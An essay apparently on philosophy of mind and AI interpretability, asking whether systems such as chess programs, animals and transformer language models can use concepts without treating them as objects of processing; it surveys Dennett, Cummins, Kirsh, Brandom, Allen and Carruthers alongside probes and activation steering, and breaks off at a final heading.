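# Whether artificial systems can use concepts without attending to them, and whether those concepts can become objects of processing

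## What it means to use a concept and what it means to process one

In chess, the knight moves two squares along one line and one square across it. A programmer can turn that rule into a short routine that stores eight pairs of numbers, such as (2, 1) and (−1, 2). The routine adds each pair to the knight's present square and discards any result that is off the board or occupied by a piece of the knight's own colour. It always lists the knight's legal moves correctly, except that it may include moves that would expose the king. But it cannot answer questions about knights. The program uses the eight pairs to generate moves, and none of its operations examines the pairs or the kind of piece they belong to.

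Philosophers of mind, psychologists who study animals and people, and, more recently, researchers who investigate how artificial neural networks compute have all examined the difference between using a concept and being able to think about it. A system might do three things with a concept such as "knight". It might apply the concept, as a chess routine does when it produces legal knight moves. It might reason about the concept's content and work out what is true of any knight, for instance that a knight always lands on a square of the opposite colour from the one it left. Or it might reason about its own representation of knights and describe how it recognises them, perhaps by the outline of a horse's head or by a code number in a table of pieces.

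Thinking about knights and thinking about how one recognises them can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. A chess grandmaster may reason about knights without knowing which visual cues let her recognise one. Conversely, a program's diagnostic routine could print "piece code 2, eight stored offsets", an accurate description of how the program handles knights, even if the program can't infer anything about knights from that description.

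It is often hard to tell from people's answers alone whether they are using a concept or processing it. The philosopher Shea points out in *Concepts at the Interface* (2024) that asking whether a concept is a good basis for generalising can be taken as a question about the concept or about the category it refers to. He and his collaborators asked people to rate concepts in this way. The raters largely agreed with one another, judging "dog" more informative than "mammal" and "spaniel" more informative than "dog". A person who gives such a rating may be assessing her own concept, or she may just be recalling that spaniels are much alike.

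### Concepts and discrimination

Shea uses "concept" only for the freely recombinable elements of deliberate thought. His definition excludes the representations a listener uses to sort speech sounds into phonemes, because she can hear the difference between two phonemes without having anything she could combine with other ideas in a thought. Under this definition, a concept that no other process can access is close to a contradiction, since a concept must be available for recombination. Asking whether a system can use a concept without attending to it requires the wider sense that Shea describes and sets aside, in which a concept is any representation of a kind or property that a system applies to cases.

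Discriminating between things takes less than using a concept. A system discriminates knights if it responds differently to knights and to other things, however it does so. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, illustrated this with a 1976 experiment in which Herrnstein and colleagues showed pigeons pictures with and without trees, including near misses such as a stick of celery and a vine climbing a wall. The birds pecked differently depending on whether a picture contained a tree, and the result was widely cited as proof that pigeons have concepts. Allen and Hauser replied that one could teach a person to pick distributors out of a heap of engine parts by shape alone, and nobody would say that this person had the concept of a distributor. On their account, recognising an X requires only some way of sorting, which may rely on properties that happen to go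 along with being an X in the cases at hand, while recognising something *as* an X requires a representation that abstracts from the features by which one identifies X's. Someone who knows what a distributor does can accept one with an unfamiliar shape and reject a part that only looks like one.

A later paper, *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), proposes a further test, which needs no language, of whether the animal monitors its own errors of discrimination. According to the paper, only an internal representation that deserves to be called a concept can explain such error detection. That seems too strong. A sorter that scores each picture could flag those with scores near the cut-off, and it would catch many of its mistakes without a richer representation of trees.

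The distributor case also shows that a person's internal definition, the conditions by which she actually sorts, can differ from the definition she recites. This difference matters a great deal for language models. Suppose the person who sorts by shape memorises a sentence from a manual saying that a distributor sends current to each spark plug in turn. She can now recite a correct definition, but if she still sorts by shape, she will put a dummy of the right shape in the distributor bin.

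A language model can always do the same, because its training text contains definitions of nearly everything. It can repeat the sentence about two squares and one square from a chess primer whether or not the computation that chooses its moves has a similar form. A correct definition is therefore poor evidence that a model has access to its own way of sorting. The informative cases are those, like the dummy distributor, where applying the recited definition and applying the internal one would give different results.

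A system may also have no single internal definition of a concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews evidence that these models use crude heuristics alongside more principled mechanisms for the same kind of task. People are similar, if Shea is right that a concept gives access to a varied store of information, only a small part of which is used on each occasion. What a system "counts as a knight" could then be too varied for a short sentence to describe.

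### Attention in people and in transformers

*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. In one kind of experiment it reviews, subjects who directed their attention to a particular orientation became better at detecting faint stripes at that orientation than at any other. A representation of the orientation guides the search, but the subjects attend to the stripes on the screen. Attending to a concept means selecting the concept itself for further flexible processing, as when a chess player stops looking for knights and asks how a knight's reach compares with a bishop's. On Shea's account, people do this in working memory, which can hold and manipulate only a little at a time. Attention largely determines what enters working memory and what stays there.

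The word has a different meaning in machine learning, and explaining the difference requires some background on neural networks. A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. Current language models use a design called the transformer, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token position, the transformer keeps one long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the start, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the token.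 By the last layer, a fixed matrix can convert it into a score for every possible next token.

Some layers work on each position separately, and Beckmann and Queloz describe these as combining information and recalling associated facts. The attention layers carry information between positions. Each contains several attention heads, and a head computes a query *q* from the residual stream at the current position, along with a key *k* and a value *v* from each position *i* up to that point. It then forms weights and a weighted sum (leaving out a scaling factor):

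a_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j),  r = Σ_i a_i v_i

The head applies a further linear step to the result *r* and adds the output to the current position's residual stream. When the text reads "Golden Gate Bridge", a head at "Bridge" can retrieve what the model has computed at "Golden Gate", so that later layers treat "Bridge" as a name for one particular bridge in San Francisco.

This mixing is called "attention" because it is selective, as *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) notes. Lindsay finds the resemblance to biological attention weak. The operation involves no recurrence and has no obvious top-down component, and under some conditions it amounts to a convolution, a standard filter from image processing. She argues that it serves more to encode each word well than to select information when resources are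 limited, and that its closest counterpart in psychology may be priming, where an earlier stimulus changes how a person encodes the next. *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023) makes a similar claim about image models.

Lindsay's description fits chat models less well than it fits the translation systems for which engineers first built transformers. In a chat model, an instruction in the text can change what a head retrieves and so act somewhat like a top-down signal. But the main difference remains, because attention heads run at every position, whatever the task, and move whatever information the chosen positions hold. When a head carries information about a knight from one word to another, the model is using the concept, but this doesn't establish whether the concept has become a topic. A transformer might still attend to concepts through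 many such routing steps.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Suppose that a chess program stores a knight's position as a list of 64 numbers, with a 1 for the square where the knight stands and a 0 for every other square. An observer can work out the colour of the knight's square by adding up the 32 entries for the dark squares, since the sum is 1 if the square is dark and 0 if it is light. But if the program finds the knight's moves only by adding offsets to the knight's position, it never computes the colour, and it would generate the same moves if every square were the same colour.

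Researchers do much the same to neural networks with probes. A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum *w · h + b* of the activations *h*. An outside observer trains it on labelled examples until the sign or size of its output indicates whether a concept applies. Beckmann and Queloz mention probes that recovered latitude and longitude from the activations of Llama-2, a language model from Meta. Such a result shows that an observer with labelled examples can calculate this information from the activations, but not whether any later layer of the model does a similar calculation.

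Probes of this kind work because networks seem to represent many concepts as directions. The activations at a layer form a vector *h* with thousands of dimensions, and for some concepts there is a vector *v* such that the projection *h · v* is large when the input involves the concept. Researchers can strengthen the concept by adding a positive multiple of *v* to *h*, remove it by subtracting the component of *h* along *v*, or put one concept in another's place by swapping the components along their two vectors. If the model's behaviour changes as expected for that change in the concept, the direction plays a causal role in that behaviour.

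In the best-known case, which Beckmann and Queloz recount, Templeton and colleagues found a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across descriptions, languages and photographs, and that responded most strongly only when the bridge was present. They then held its activation at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," instead of denying that it had one, as it ordinarily would.

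Ten times the maximum is far outside ordinary operation, so the result shows what the direction can cause but is weaker evidence of what it usually does. Directions also overlap, because a network represents more concepts than a layer has neurons, so pushing along one slightly changes others. Still, the experiment goes beyond any probe by demonstrating that the model uses the concept. The concept dominated the answer to a question about something else, but nothing in that answer indicates that the model had picked out the concept, compared it with another or noticed that it was unusually strong.

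The structure of a transformer gives a reason to expect such a gap. The weights determine when a direction becomes active, just as the routine's stored offsets determine how a knight can move, but each layer takes only activations as input. Later layers can therefore receive the classification "knight" without the grounds for it. Training might also produce activations that describe those grounds, but whether it does is an empirical question.

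### Two questions

A concept should count as an object of processing only if other operations can take up the same representation as the task requires, to name it, compare it, alter it or reason about it. A fixed reaction to the concept is not enough. Beckmann and Queloz describe how a layer may respond to a strong "cat" direction by adding "mammal" and "furriness". Almost any active concept in a neural network feeds into something further on, so if such reactions were enough, almost every concept in use would be an object of processing. Anthropic gives the example of "France", which, once active in the J-space (the small part of a model's activations that is poised to be put into words), lets Claude go on to the country's capital, its currency or its continent. This is flexible processing of the concept's content, whether or not Claude could say how it recognises a mention of France. Such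 flexibility comes in degrees, so some concepts will be borderline.

Given these definitions, the question is whether a concept can influence how a system handles the cases it is given when no other operation in the system, apart from fixed reactions, can work on that concept. Evidence that this is possible requires an intervention showing that the concept has this influence, and a varied set of tests that find no other operation able to work on it. The tests must be varied because failure to answer one question may show only that the system lacks a word for the concept.

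The other question is whether the same concept can then become an object of processing. This requires the system to process the representation it uses to sort cases, rather than a second one with the same name that it learned from descriptions. If there is only one representation, changing it should alter both how the system sorts cases and what it says or infers about the concept.

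## Philosophical arguments about using a concept and thinking about it

### The queen that came out early

A description of a system's behavior can be good even if the system contains no representation that matches it. The standard example is a chess program in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay "A Cure for the Common Code?", reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). Dennett repeats a rival programmer's complaint about the program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The complaint was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet although the program had explicit representations at many levels, none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

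Dennett directed the example at Jerry Fodor, who held in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people and animals think by computing over sentences in an inner code. As Dennett reads him, Fodor takes believing something to consist in having an inner sentence with that meaning installed in the right way in one's head. The argument against this runs as follows:

1. If believing something requires an inner sentence that means it, a system without the sentence lacks the belief.
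2. The chess program has no inner sentence about getting its queen out early.
3. The program does believe that it should get its queen out early, because attributing the belief to it predicts its play.
4. So believing something does not require an inner sentence that means it.

The argument depends mainly on step 3, which Dennett supports with cases unrelated to chess. Most people believe that wild zebras do not wear overcoats, though they had probably never thought about it until they read it. He also imagines a robot, Ruth, whose internal processes model those of a woman named Mary, and a second robot, Sally, whose program is equivalent to Ruth's but computes differently. Sally's delays and errors may differ from Mary's, but Dennett says that if Mary believes something, Sally does too, because attributing the belief to Sally predicts her actions just as well.

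Fodor can resist step 3. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) explains that he demands explicit representation only in "core cases", where a thought occurs and causes behaviour, and lets other attitudes be mere dispositions. He can then say that the program is disposed to move its queen early but has no thought about doing so. He and Dennett would then agree about everything that happens in the machine and differ over the word "thinks". They also disagree empirically about whether people and animals reason using inner sentences. Dennett allows that they might, but he does not believe that a hamster whose choices fit Bayesian decision theory must contain the formulas of that theory.

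Dennett's example has less to do with concepts than it seems to. A chess program must represent its queen in order to move it. But Dennett's program had nothing that linked the queen to the opening phase of the game, and it may not have represented the opening phase at all. An observer who says that the queen comes out "early" is applying a concept to the program's play, which doesn't show that the program uses that concept.

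### What the running program contains

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, takes up Dennett's story and argues that what matters is which representations a system builds or stores while it runs, not what the text of its program contains. Suppose the program has a general rule to bring out the highest-rated piece in a certain circumstance, which usually arises in the opening. The rule does not mention the queen, but when the program runs, it constructs the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN early in most games. Cummins sets this case aside as boring, but it matters in practice because someone who read only the code would conclude that the goal did not exist.

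Cummins describes several ways in which a program that never constructs such a goal could still contain information about the queen, and calls all of them "inexplicit".

Some information is implicit in a program's flow of control. Cummins imagines a fault-diagnosis program that checks a circuit's capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When the program reaches the capacitor check, it has the information that the power supply is fine, although nothing in its memory records this. Similarly, a chess program might consider its pieces from the lowest-rated upwards and reach the queen only if no lesser piece has an acceptable move. If the programmer wrote the scoring routine with the middle game and endgame in mind, it will favor aggressive moves, so few opening moves will score well and the program will reach the queen far too soon.

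Other information is partly in the environment. Directions such as "two lefts, then a right, then the fourth house" lead to a particular address, but nobody could work out the address from them without a map or the streets themselves. Similarly, a chess program might use weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which a good opponent exploits until only the queen can protect the program's knights. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out is then the opponent's goal.

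Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Even then, Cummins denies that the program believes it should deploy the queen early. While it runs, it represents the positions of the pieces and the fact that the game has just begun, but it merely executes the instruction, as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The program cannot use the instruction as a premise in reasoning or weigh it against evidence. A file containing the instruction may be on the computer's disk, but that file is data for the interpreter, the separate software that carries out the program's instructions.

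An investigator could tell these cases apart by intervening. If the program contains an instruction to bring its queen out, deleting that instruction would stop it from doing so. If the information lies in the flow of control, changing the order of the search would have the same effect. If the information lies partly in the environment, the unchanged program would stop bringing its queen out when it played opponents who did not chase the queen.

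Cummins's distinction between executing a rule and representing it also applies to the knight in a chess program. A programmer can store the knight's eight offsets in a table or write eight instructions that each try one square. Both versions generate the same moves, but the first reads the offsets as data, while the second just executes the instructions. The table does not yet amount to knowledge in Cummins's sense, because knowledge must be available as a premise and open to assessment against evidence, and the move routine only adds the table's entries to the knight's square. However, other routines could use the table too. A programmer could add one that compares it with the king's table, without changing the move routine. Cummins makes a related point about diagnostic programs, where whether a rule is in memory matters only if the system is supposed to be able to alter its own rules.

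A critic may object that this argument depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The chess program and its interpreter run on one machine, and if they count as a single system, that system does represent the instruction about the queen. Cummins can reply that the interpreter reads the instruction only to carry it out and never uses it to reason about chess. But this reply makes the argument depend on what can use a representation rather than on whether one exists.

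### Explicitness as ease of use

The philosopher David Kirsh argued in his doctoral thesis, *Representation and Rationality* (1983), that an account of what a system knows does not settle how the system uses that knowledge or gets access to it. *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) examines what people have in mind when they call information explicit. According to Steiner's account of the paper, the usual model is a word on a page, which has a definite location and meaning, keeps that meaning when someone moves it, and is immediately intelligible to a reader of the language. Kirsh thinks this model is misleading because a structure can be present and still be of little use. He ties explicitness mainly to how quickly a system can retrieve and use information.

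His conditions are correspondingly about processing. The system must be able to separate symbols easily and identify each one trivially. It must be able to read a symbol in constant time (a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the problem), and the symbol must fit within the attention span of whatever operates on it. What the symbol explicitly encodes then depends on the processes it sets off in constant time.

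Chess programs illustrate why the user matters. Suppose a program stores the position as a list of 64 squares, each with a code for the piece standing there. It can look up what is on e4 in one step, but to find the white king it may have to search the whole list. If it instead stores a list of pieces with their squares, it can look up the king's location in one step but has to search for what is on e4. Both lists describe the same position, but each makes explicit some information that the program would have to work out from the other.

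The same measure applies to the knight's table. If the files and ranks are numbered from 1 to 8, the colour of a square depends on whether the sum of its two numbers is odd or even. Each of the knight's offsets consists of a 2 and a 1, with plus or minus signs, so it adds up to an odd number and every knight move changes the colour of the square. A routine could establish this in eight short steps by adding up each pair in the table. The fact is close to explicit for a program with such a routine, but a program that only generates moves cannot reach it, even though the arithmetic is simple.

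Kirsh's conditions are hard to apply as they stand. A chessboard has a fixed size, so even searching all 64 squares takes at most a fixed number of steps, and "constant time" excludes almost nothing without a tighter limit. For ordinary language the condition seems too strict, because the time needed to understand a sentence grows with its length. Steiner's more basic complaint is that Kirsh and others with similar views treat what a system can do with a representation as a property of the representation. They also blur the difference between information that a system could retrieve at a given moment and information that it is processing then.

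Steiner's best example is a perceptual module whose results influence behaviour although the rest of the system cannot access them. The module may well contain a distinct structure that carries a particular piece of information. Steiner counts that information as explicitly represented, even if the structure shares some of its neurons with other structures, but a purely procedural test does not, because few processes can use it. In his terms, a representation can be in a system without being a representation *for* the system. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) proposes a compromise that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

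Both sides can agree on what the module contains and what has access to it, so whether to call its information "explicit" is a question about a word. The case still matters because, if the structure represents a kind or property and no other operation can work on it, it is a concept in use that is not an object of processing. Describing the case requires asking both which structures exist, as Steiner does, and what can use them, as Kirsh does.

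### Dogs, cats and words

In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett gives the example of an animal that can sort things by a concept but cannot think about the concept. A dog and its owner might agree perfectly on which things are cats, but the dog, he argues, cannot ask itself whether it knows what cats are, wonder whether cats are animals, or try to separate what is essential to being a cat from what is incidental. In his view, concepts, unlike cats, are not things in the dog's world, because the dog has no language.

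Dennett argues, roughly, that an animal needs only some inner state that responds to cats in order to sort them. To consider the concept, it needs something it can attend to when no cat is around. A word meets that need because a person can say it to herself, repeat it and put it next to another word, an idea Dennett also develops in "Learning and Labeling" (1993). A dog has no such labels, so its concept stays tied to its encounters with cats.

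The argument helps reconcile two of Dennett's claims that Andy Clark identifies in *That Special Something* (2002). Dennett counts people, dogs, insects and even thermostats as believers in essentially the same theoretical sense, yet he also insists that human minds are deeply different from those of other animals. On his view, believing something about cats requires very little, far less than examining one's concept of a cat.

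But the dog's supposed failures differ in kind, since whether cats are animals is a question about cats, while whether one knows what cats are is a question about oneself. Dennett's argument also doesn't show that labels have to be words. A chess program's code number for a knight has some of the advantages of a word, because it remains available when no knight is on the board, and the program can pass it between routines or use it to look up the knight's value. Having a label is also not enough, since many programs use the code only to look things up and never derive anything about knights from it.

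José Luis Bermúdez offers a more detailed argument for the need for language in *Thinking without Words* (2003). He grants animals and infants genuine thoughts about the world, but he denies that they can think about thoughts. His argument has these steps:

1. To think about a thought, and not just have it, a thinker must hold it in mind in a form that displays its structure, because the structure determines what follows from it.
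2. The possible forms are sentences of a public language, sentences of an inner code, and pictures, maps or models.
3. A thinker has no conscious access to sentences of an inner code, so she cannot hold them in mind and examine them.
4. Pictures, maps and models can represent a situation, but they do not display the logical structure of a thought about it.
5. So thinking about thoughts requires sentences of a public language.

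Step 4 is somewhat persuasive. A diagram of a chess position can show a knight that can take a pawn, but it does not show the thought "if the knight takes the pawn, White loses the queen" as a conditional whose two parts one could examine separately.

A program can display that structure without using a public language. It might store the conditional as a small tree, with a node for "if" and a branch for each part. A second routine could follow the branches, check whether the knight can take the pawn, and reject the plan if losing the queen is unacceptable. The trees are not a language anyone speaks, and the routine can read them without conscious access because the programmer has connected it to the memory that stores them. So step 3 does not carry over from people to programs.

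Bermúdez could say that the tree is a kind of sentence, since it has parts and rules for combining them. But then his conclusion would be that thinking about thoughts requires a structured format, but not public words. Or he could say that the routine accesses the tree below the level of thought. There is a fairly clear difference between what a person considers and what happens unnoticed in her brain, but nobody has shown how to draw that distinction in a chess program. If both sides agree on what the routine does with the tree, they are disagreeing about the word "thinking". Step 1 still holds as a constraint on design, because a process can examine the parts of something only if its format makes them available.

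A concept need not be represented in anything like a sentence for a system to examine it. Suppose a routine takes a chess program's table of the knight's eight move offsets and replaces every 2 with a 3. The table now describes the camel, a piece in chess variants that moves three squares in one direction and one square across. The two numbers in each offset add up to an even number, so by checking all eight offsets, the routine can establish that a camel never leaves the colour it starts on. The routine has altered a concept and derived a consequence of the change. If the program's move generator reads the altered table, the program is using the same representation that the routine examines. Bermúdez may still be right that people need words to do something similar, but that claim about human psychology needs evidence from people.

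### When sorting is not enough to have a concept

So far this report has used "concept" in a wide sense, in which both a dog and a simple program can have concepts. Several philosophers reserve the word for something more demanding, and it is reasonable to suspect that they are merely talking about something else. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers suggests testing for this by forbidding the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree.

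Under Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* she can conceive of, and that *b* is *F*, for any object *b* she can think about. For example, a person who can think that the knight is in danger and that the bishop is safe must also be able to think that the knight is safe and that the bishop is in danger. Evans reasoned that a thought is the joint exercise of separate abilities, and that someone who can exercise an ability in only one combination does not have it as a separate ability. He restricted the constraint to combinations that make sense, so it does not require anyone to be able to think that a bishop is divisible by three.

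Chess programs often contain representations of both sorts. Many have a single flag that records whether White may still castle on the king's side. The flag concerns White, but no part of it represents White in a way the program could reuse elsewhere. The list of 64 squares, by contrast, can record any of the twelve kinds of piece (six for each colour) on any square. This gives 768 combinations, including a pawn on the back rank, which the rules of chess never allow. Within this tiny domain the program meets Evans's demand, yet it cannot work out anything about knights in general. Recombination is therefore not sufficient for reasoning about a concept, though it may be necessary.

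The best objection to the generality constraint is that it requires too much. In "Invertebrate Concepts Confront the Generality Constraint (and Win)" (2009), Peter Carruthers argued that having a concept requires only the ability to combine it with some others, and that insects such as bees can do this. Even without using the word "concept", Evans and Carruthers might disagree about which combinations bees can represent, and experiments could settle that. If they agreed about the bees, they would be left disagreeing only about how much recombination is needed to call something a concept.

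Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom explain concept use in terms of inference. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Sellars argued that reporting a colour takes more than responding to it reliably. Brandom makes the point in *Articulating Reasons* (2000) with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. If reliable responses were enough for having a concept, the parrot would have the concept of red, and a piece of iron would have the concept of wetness, because it reliably rusts in wet surroundings. According to Brandom, the parrot doesn't grasp what follows from its words. A person who says the same thing in the same situations knows that a red thing is coloured and is not green, and that calling something scarlet is a reason to call it red. She can also give reasons for her report, and others can hold her to it.

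On Brandom's view, a routine that accepts legal knight moves and rejects all others has no more grasp of a concept than a parrot trained to say "red". A program that can also derive that the knight's next square will have the opposite colour can make one of the necessary inferences, but it would need many more. One difficulty is that passing from "red" to "coloured" can itself be a trained response. A trainer could teach the parrot to say "coloured" whenever it hears "red", and nobody would credit the parrot with a concept for doing so. Adding more responses of this kind would not obviously help, so Brandom needs a distinction between drawing an inference and merely producing a trained response.

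On Robert Brandom's normative account, to make a claim is to take on a commitment that one may or may not be entitled to, and to be answerable for it to others. In *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, he separates the empirical question of how a creature or machine manages to think from the normative question of what counts as thinking, and assigns the second to philosophers. This makes much of the dispute over whether machines have concepts verbal. If two people agree on every inference a program can draw and on how its users treat its claims, but disagree about whether it "really" has concepts, they are disagreeing about the standard for having them. Whether the program can draw those inferences is still a factual question, as is whether the inferences start from the internal state it uses to sort things or from a separate list of sentences.

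The contrast between parrots and people also leaves out much of what animals do. *What's Inside a Thinking Animal* (2014) points out that a dog can recognise a cat from many quite different patterns of stimulation. This capacity to reidentify something lets an animal gather knowledge about it over time and use that knowledge at the next meeting, possibly with some inference. A dog that has learned in this way does more than the trained parrot, though it may be unable to give reasons. Any account of what the dog can do has to include this capacity, even if Brandom withholds the word "concept" from the dog.

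John Haugeland's condition, in *Having Thought* (1998), concerns the rules that make something what it is. A knight is whatever plays the knight's part in a game of chess, even a bottle cap if the players agree on it. Seeing something as a knight therefore depends on holding it to what the rules allow, not on responding to its shape. If a perceiver seems to see a knight slide three squares along a file, she cannot just accept this as another fact about knights. She may look again, object to the move, or eventually conclude that the players are not playing chess. Haugeland calls this insistence on the rules a commitment. He thinks it requires having a stake in the game, and elsewhere in the book he complains that "computers don't give a damn".

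Almost any chess program will reject a sliding move by a knight. Haugeland can reply that the insistence belongs to the programmer, since the program has nothing to lose and could not decide to abandon the game. A critic can answer by imagining a robot with more of the relevant behaviour. The robot watches a board through a camera and takes another picture when it registers an impossible move. If the move still looks impossible, it objects, and after several such moves it stops treating the game as chess. It might even retrain its piece recogniser when the errors turn out to be its own. Whether engineers can make this work beyond a few situations they foresaw is a question about what systems can do. If they succeeded and Haugeland still denied that the robot saw knights, the disagreement would be about whether a machine can care about anything and whether perception requires caring, rather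 than about how the robot handles chess pieces.

Before it can look again, the robot has to treat its own first classification as possibly mistaken, which the simple move routine does not do. Allen's error-monitoring criterion requires something similar of an animal. It is not obvious that a system can do this without representing its own states.

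## Whether a system must represent itself to treat its concepts as objects

Suppose a program watches a chessboard through a camera and has to tell which pieces are knights. It turns the image of each piece into a list of numbers *x* that describe the outline, and it stores a list of weights *w* of the same length. If the weighted sum w · x is above zero, the program labels the piece a knight (ŷ = 1), and otherwise it does not (ŷ = 0). When the piece moves, a second routine looks for the move in the table of the knight's eight offsets. No other piece moves in that way, so the result settles whether the piece is a knight (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The program then adjusts its weights:

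w ← w + (y − ŷ)x

If the label was right, y − ŷ is zero and the weights don't change. If the program mistook a bishop for a knight, it subtracts the bishop's outline from the weights, which lowers the score of anything with a similar outline. This is the perceptron rule, one of the oldest learning rules for neural networks. If any set of weights would separate the knights from the other pieces, the rule finds one after a finite number of mistakes.

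The program catches and learns from its own errors, but it has no name for itself and stores no statement about what it does. Philosophers, psychologists and designers of AI systems would disagree about whether it treats its concept of a knight as something that could be mistaken, because they disagree about how much of itself a system must represent to do that.

### Reasoning about chess

Some reasoning about a concept requires no self-representation. The table of offsets shows that every move takes a knight to a square of the other colour, so a routine can infer that a knight never returns to its starting square in an odd number of moves. This inference does not refer to the program. The table is a representation, but the routine uses it to reason about knights, as a person uses the word "knight" to say that knights can jump. She would be talking about the word itself if she said, for example,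 that "knight" has six letters.

The program could not, however, learn by reasoning about chess that it mistakes bishops for knights when the bishops face away from the camera. This is a fact about how its particular classifier sorts pieces, so a system can represent it only by representing the classifier. The learning rule alters the classifier's weights without representing the classifier. It always alters them in the same fixed way, so it does not make them an object of processing.

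### Allen's criterion

The error-monitoring test in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, by the philosopher Colin Allen, sets three conditions for reasonably crediting an animal with a concept, such as that of a tree:

1. The animal systematically tells some trees from some other things.
2. It can detect some of the mistakes it makes in doing so.
3. Because it can detect them, it can learn to tell trees from other things more accurately.

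Some ants fail the second condition. They carry dead nestmates out of the nest but recognise them only by an acid that dead ants give off, so they cannot tell a dead ant from a living one with the acid on it. They also cannot detect this mistake, because they have no other way to check whether an ant is dead. Allen argues that to detect such an error, an animal needs a concept, meaning an internal standard of comparison that represents the world independently of what the animal perceives at that moment.

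The camera program fits this account well. Its weights alone could never show that a label was wrong. The table of offsets provides the standard for judging labels because it specifies how a knight moves, regardless of what the knight looks like.

But a system can also detect errors without a separate standard. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) describes two ways in which a brain might notice its own mistake just after responding. Two circuits might process the same sensory data in parallel and signal an error when their conclusions differ. Or evidence might keep accumulating after the response, so that the brain infers an error if the later evidence points the other way. A camera program could do the second by labelling a piece after one frame, adding up the scores from later frames, and withdrawing the label if the total fell below zero.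 Allen could reply that the running total is detached from what the camera registers at any one moment. That reply would save his argument, but it would also commit him to accepting that a sum of past scores is enough for a concept.

Allen presents his criterion as empirical. He says that his conditions need be neither necessary nor sufficient for having a concept, and he compares them to blood on a pair of socks, which is good evidence that the owner is a murderer although bloody socks are no part of what murder is. The comparison is weak because detectives know what murder is and have identified murderers in other ways, so they can find out how reliable bloodstains are as a sign. Nobody can check the three conditions like this, since there is no independent way of telling which animals have concepts. Experiments can show whether an animal meets each condition, but the claim that an animal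 meeting all three has a concept is a proposal about how to use the word "concept".

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and young vervets, which sometimes give the wrong call, improve with time. If they improve because they notice their mistakes, and not just because other monkeys' reactions train them, they meet Allen's conditions. Donald Davidson could have accepted this and still denied that vervets have concepts or beliefs. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he argued that a creature with beliefs must understand that a belief can be false. A man who is surprised to find no coin in his pocket comes to think that his belief was false, and Davidson held that this requires the concept of belief, which in turn requires language.

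The camera program has a concept of a knight by Allen's conditions, if they apply to machines at all, but not by Davidson's. This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "concept", but there is also a factual question about what happens in the program when y and ŷ differ, and whether it includes anything like the thought "I was wrong".

### Monitoring without metarepresentation

The program's code shows that it stores the label "knight" for the piece on f3 before the move. After the move, it has a second label, "not a knight", for the same piece, and it subtracts one label from the other. Both labels are about the piece. The first is also a record of the program's own earlier classification, but the program does not represent it as a classification or as its own.

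In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers argues that psychologists have conflated two kinds of process that the program distinguishes. An executive process monitors and controls other processes, for example by directing attention or holding something in working memory. A metarepresentational process represents mental states as mental states, as when a person reports that she feels unsure. In people the two often occur together, because whatever enters working memory also reaches the system that interprets minds, which may then classify a memory as a memory. Carruthers thinks people can use the memory without classifying it as one. He points to people with autism, who often have severe difficulty with metarepresentation but can still retrieve and use memories.

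Carruthers reinterprets experiments in which monkeys can decline a trial instead of answering it. In some, the animal has to remember what was on a screen, and it tends to decline when its memory is poor. A person who did the same would say that she took the test only if she could recall the picture. Carruthers proposes that both the person and the monkey follow a simpler rule: take the test if such-and-such was on the screen, and otherwise decline. The memory image fills in the "such-and-such". If there is no image, the rule has nothing to apply to, and the animal declines without thinking about its memory.

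In other experiments, the animal judges whether a display is sparse or dense. Carruthers suggests that it rehearses pressing a key, rates the action as unlikely to succeed, and so comes to dislike it. Rehearsal needs working memory, which would explain why a second task that occupies attention disrupts opting out. Rating its own action does in a sense require the animal to represent itself, because it represents something it could do. But pressing a key is a bodily movement, and representing a movement isn't metarepresentation.

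Carruthers's explanation of opting out applies easily to the camera program. A programmer could add a rule that withholds the label whenever w · x is close to zero and waits for the piece to move. The program would only be comparing a number with a threshold, though an observer would say it was unsure about the piece. The case is less clear for the monkeys, because nobody can inspect how they decide in the way a programmer can read code, and both explanations predict that they will opt out of hard trials. Carruthers proposes a test that, as far as he knew, nobody had run. He predicts that people with poor metarepresentation but intact working memory should opt out at the right times, but that their reports of uncertainty should match the difficulty of the trials much less well. If so, opting out would not require metarepresentation, though most people might still use it.

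Vervet monkeys provide some indirect support. The primatologists Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney found that a mother called in the same way whether or not she could see that her offspring had noticed a predator. Vervets therefore seem to correct their calls without keeping track of what other monkeys know. They might still represent their own states, but their error correction is no evidence that they do.

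### Information that lasts

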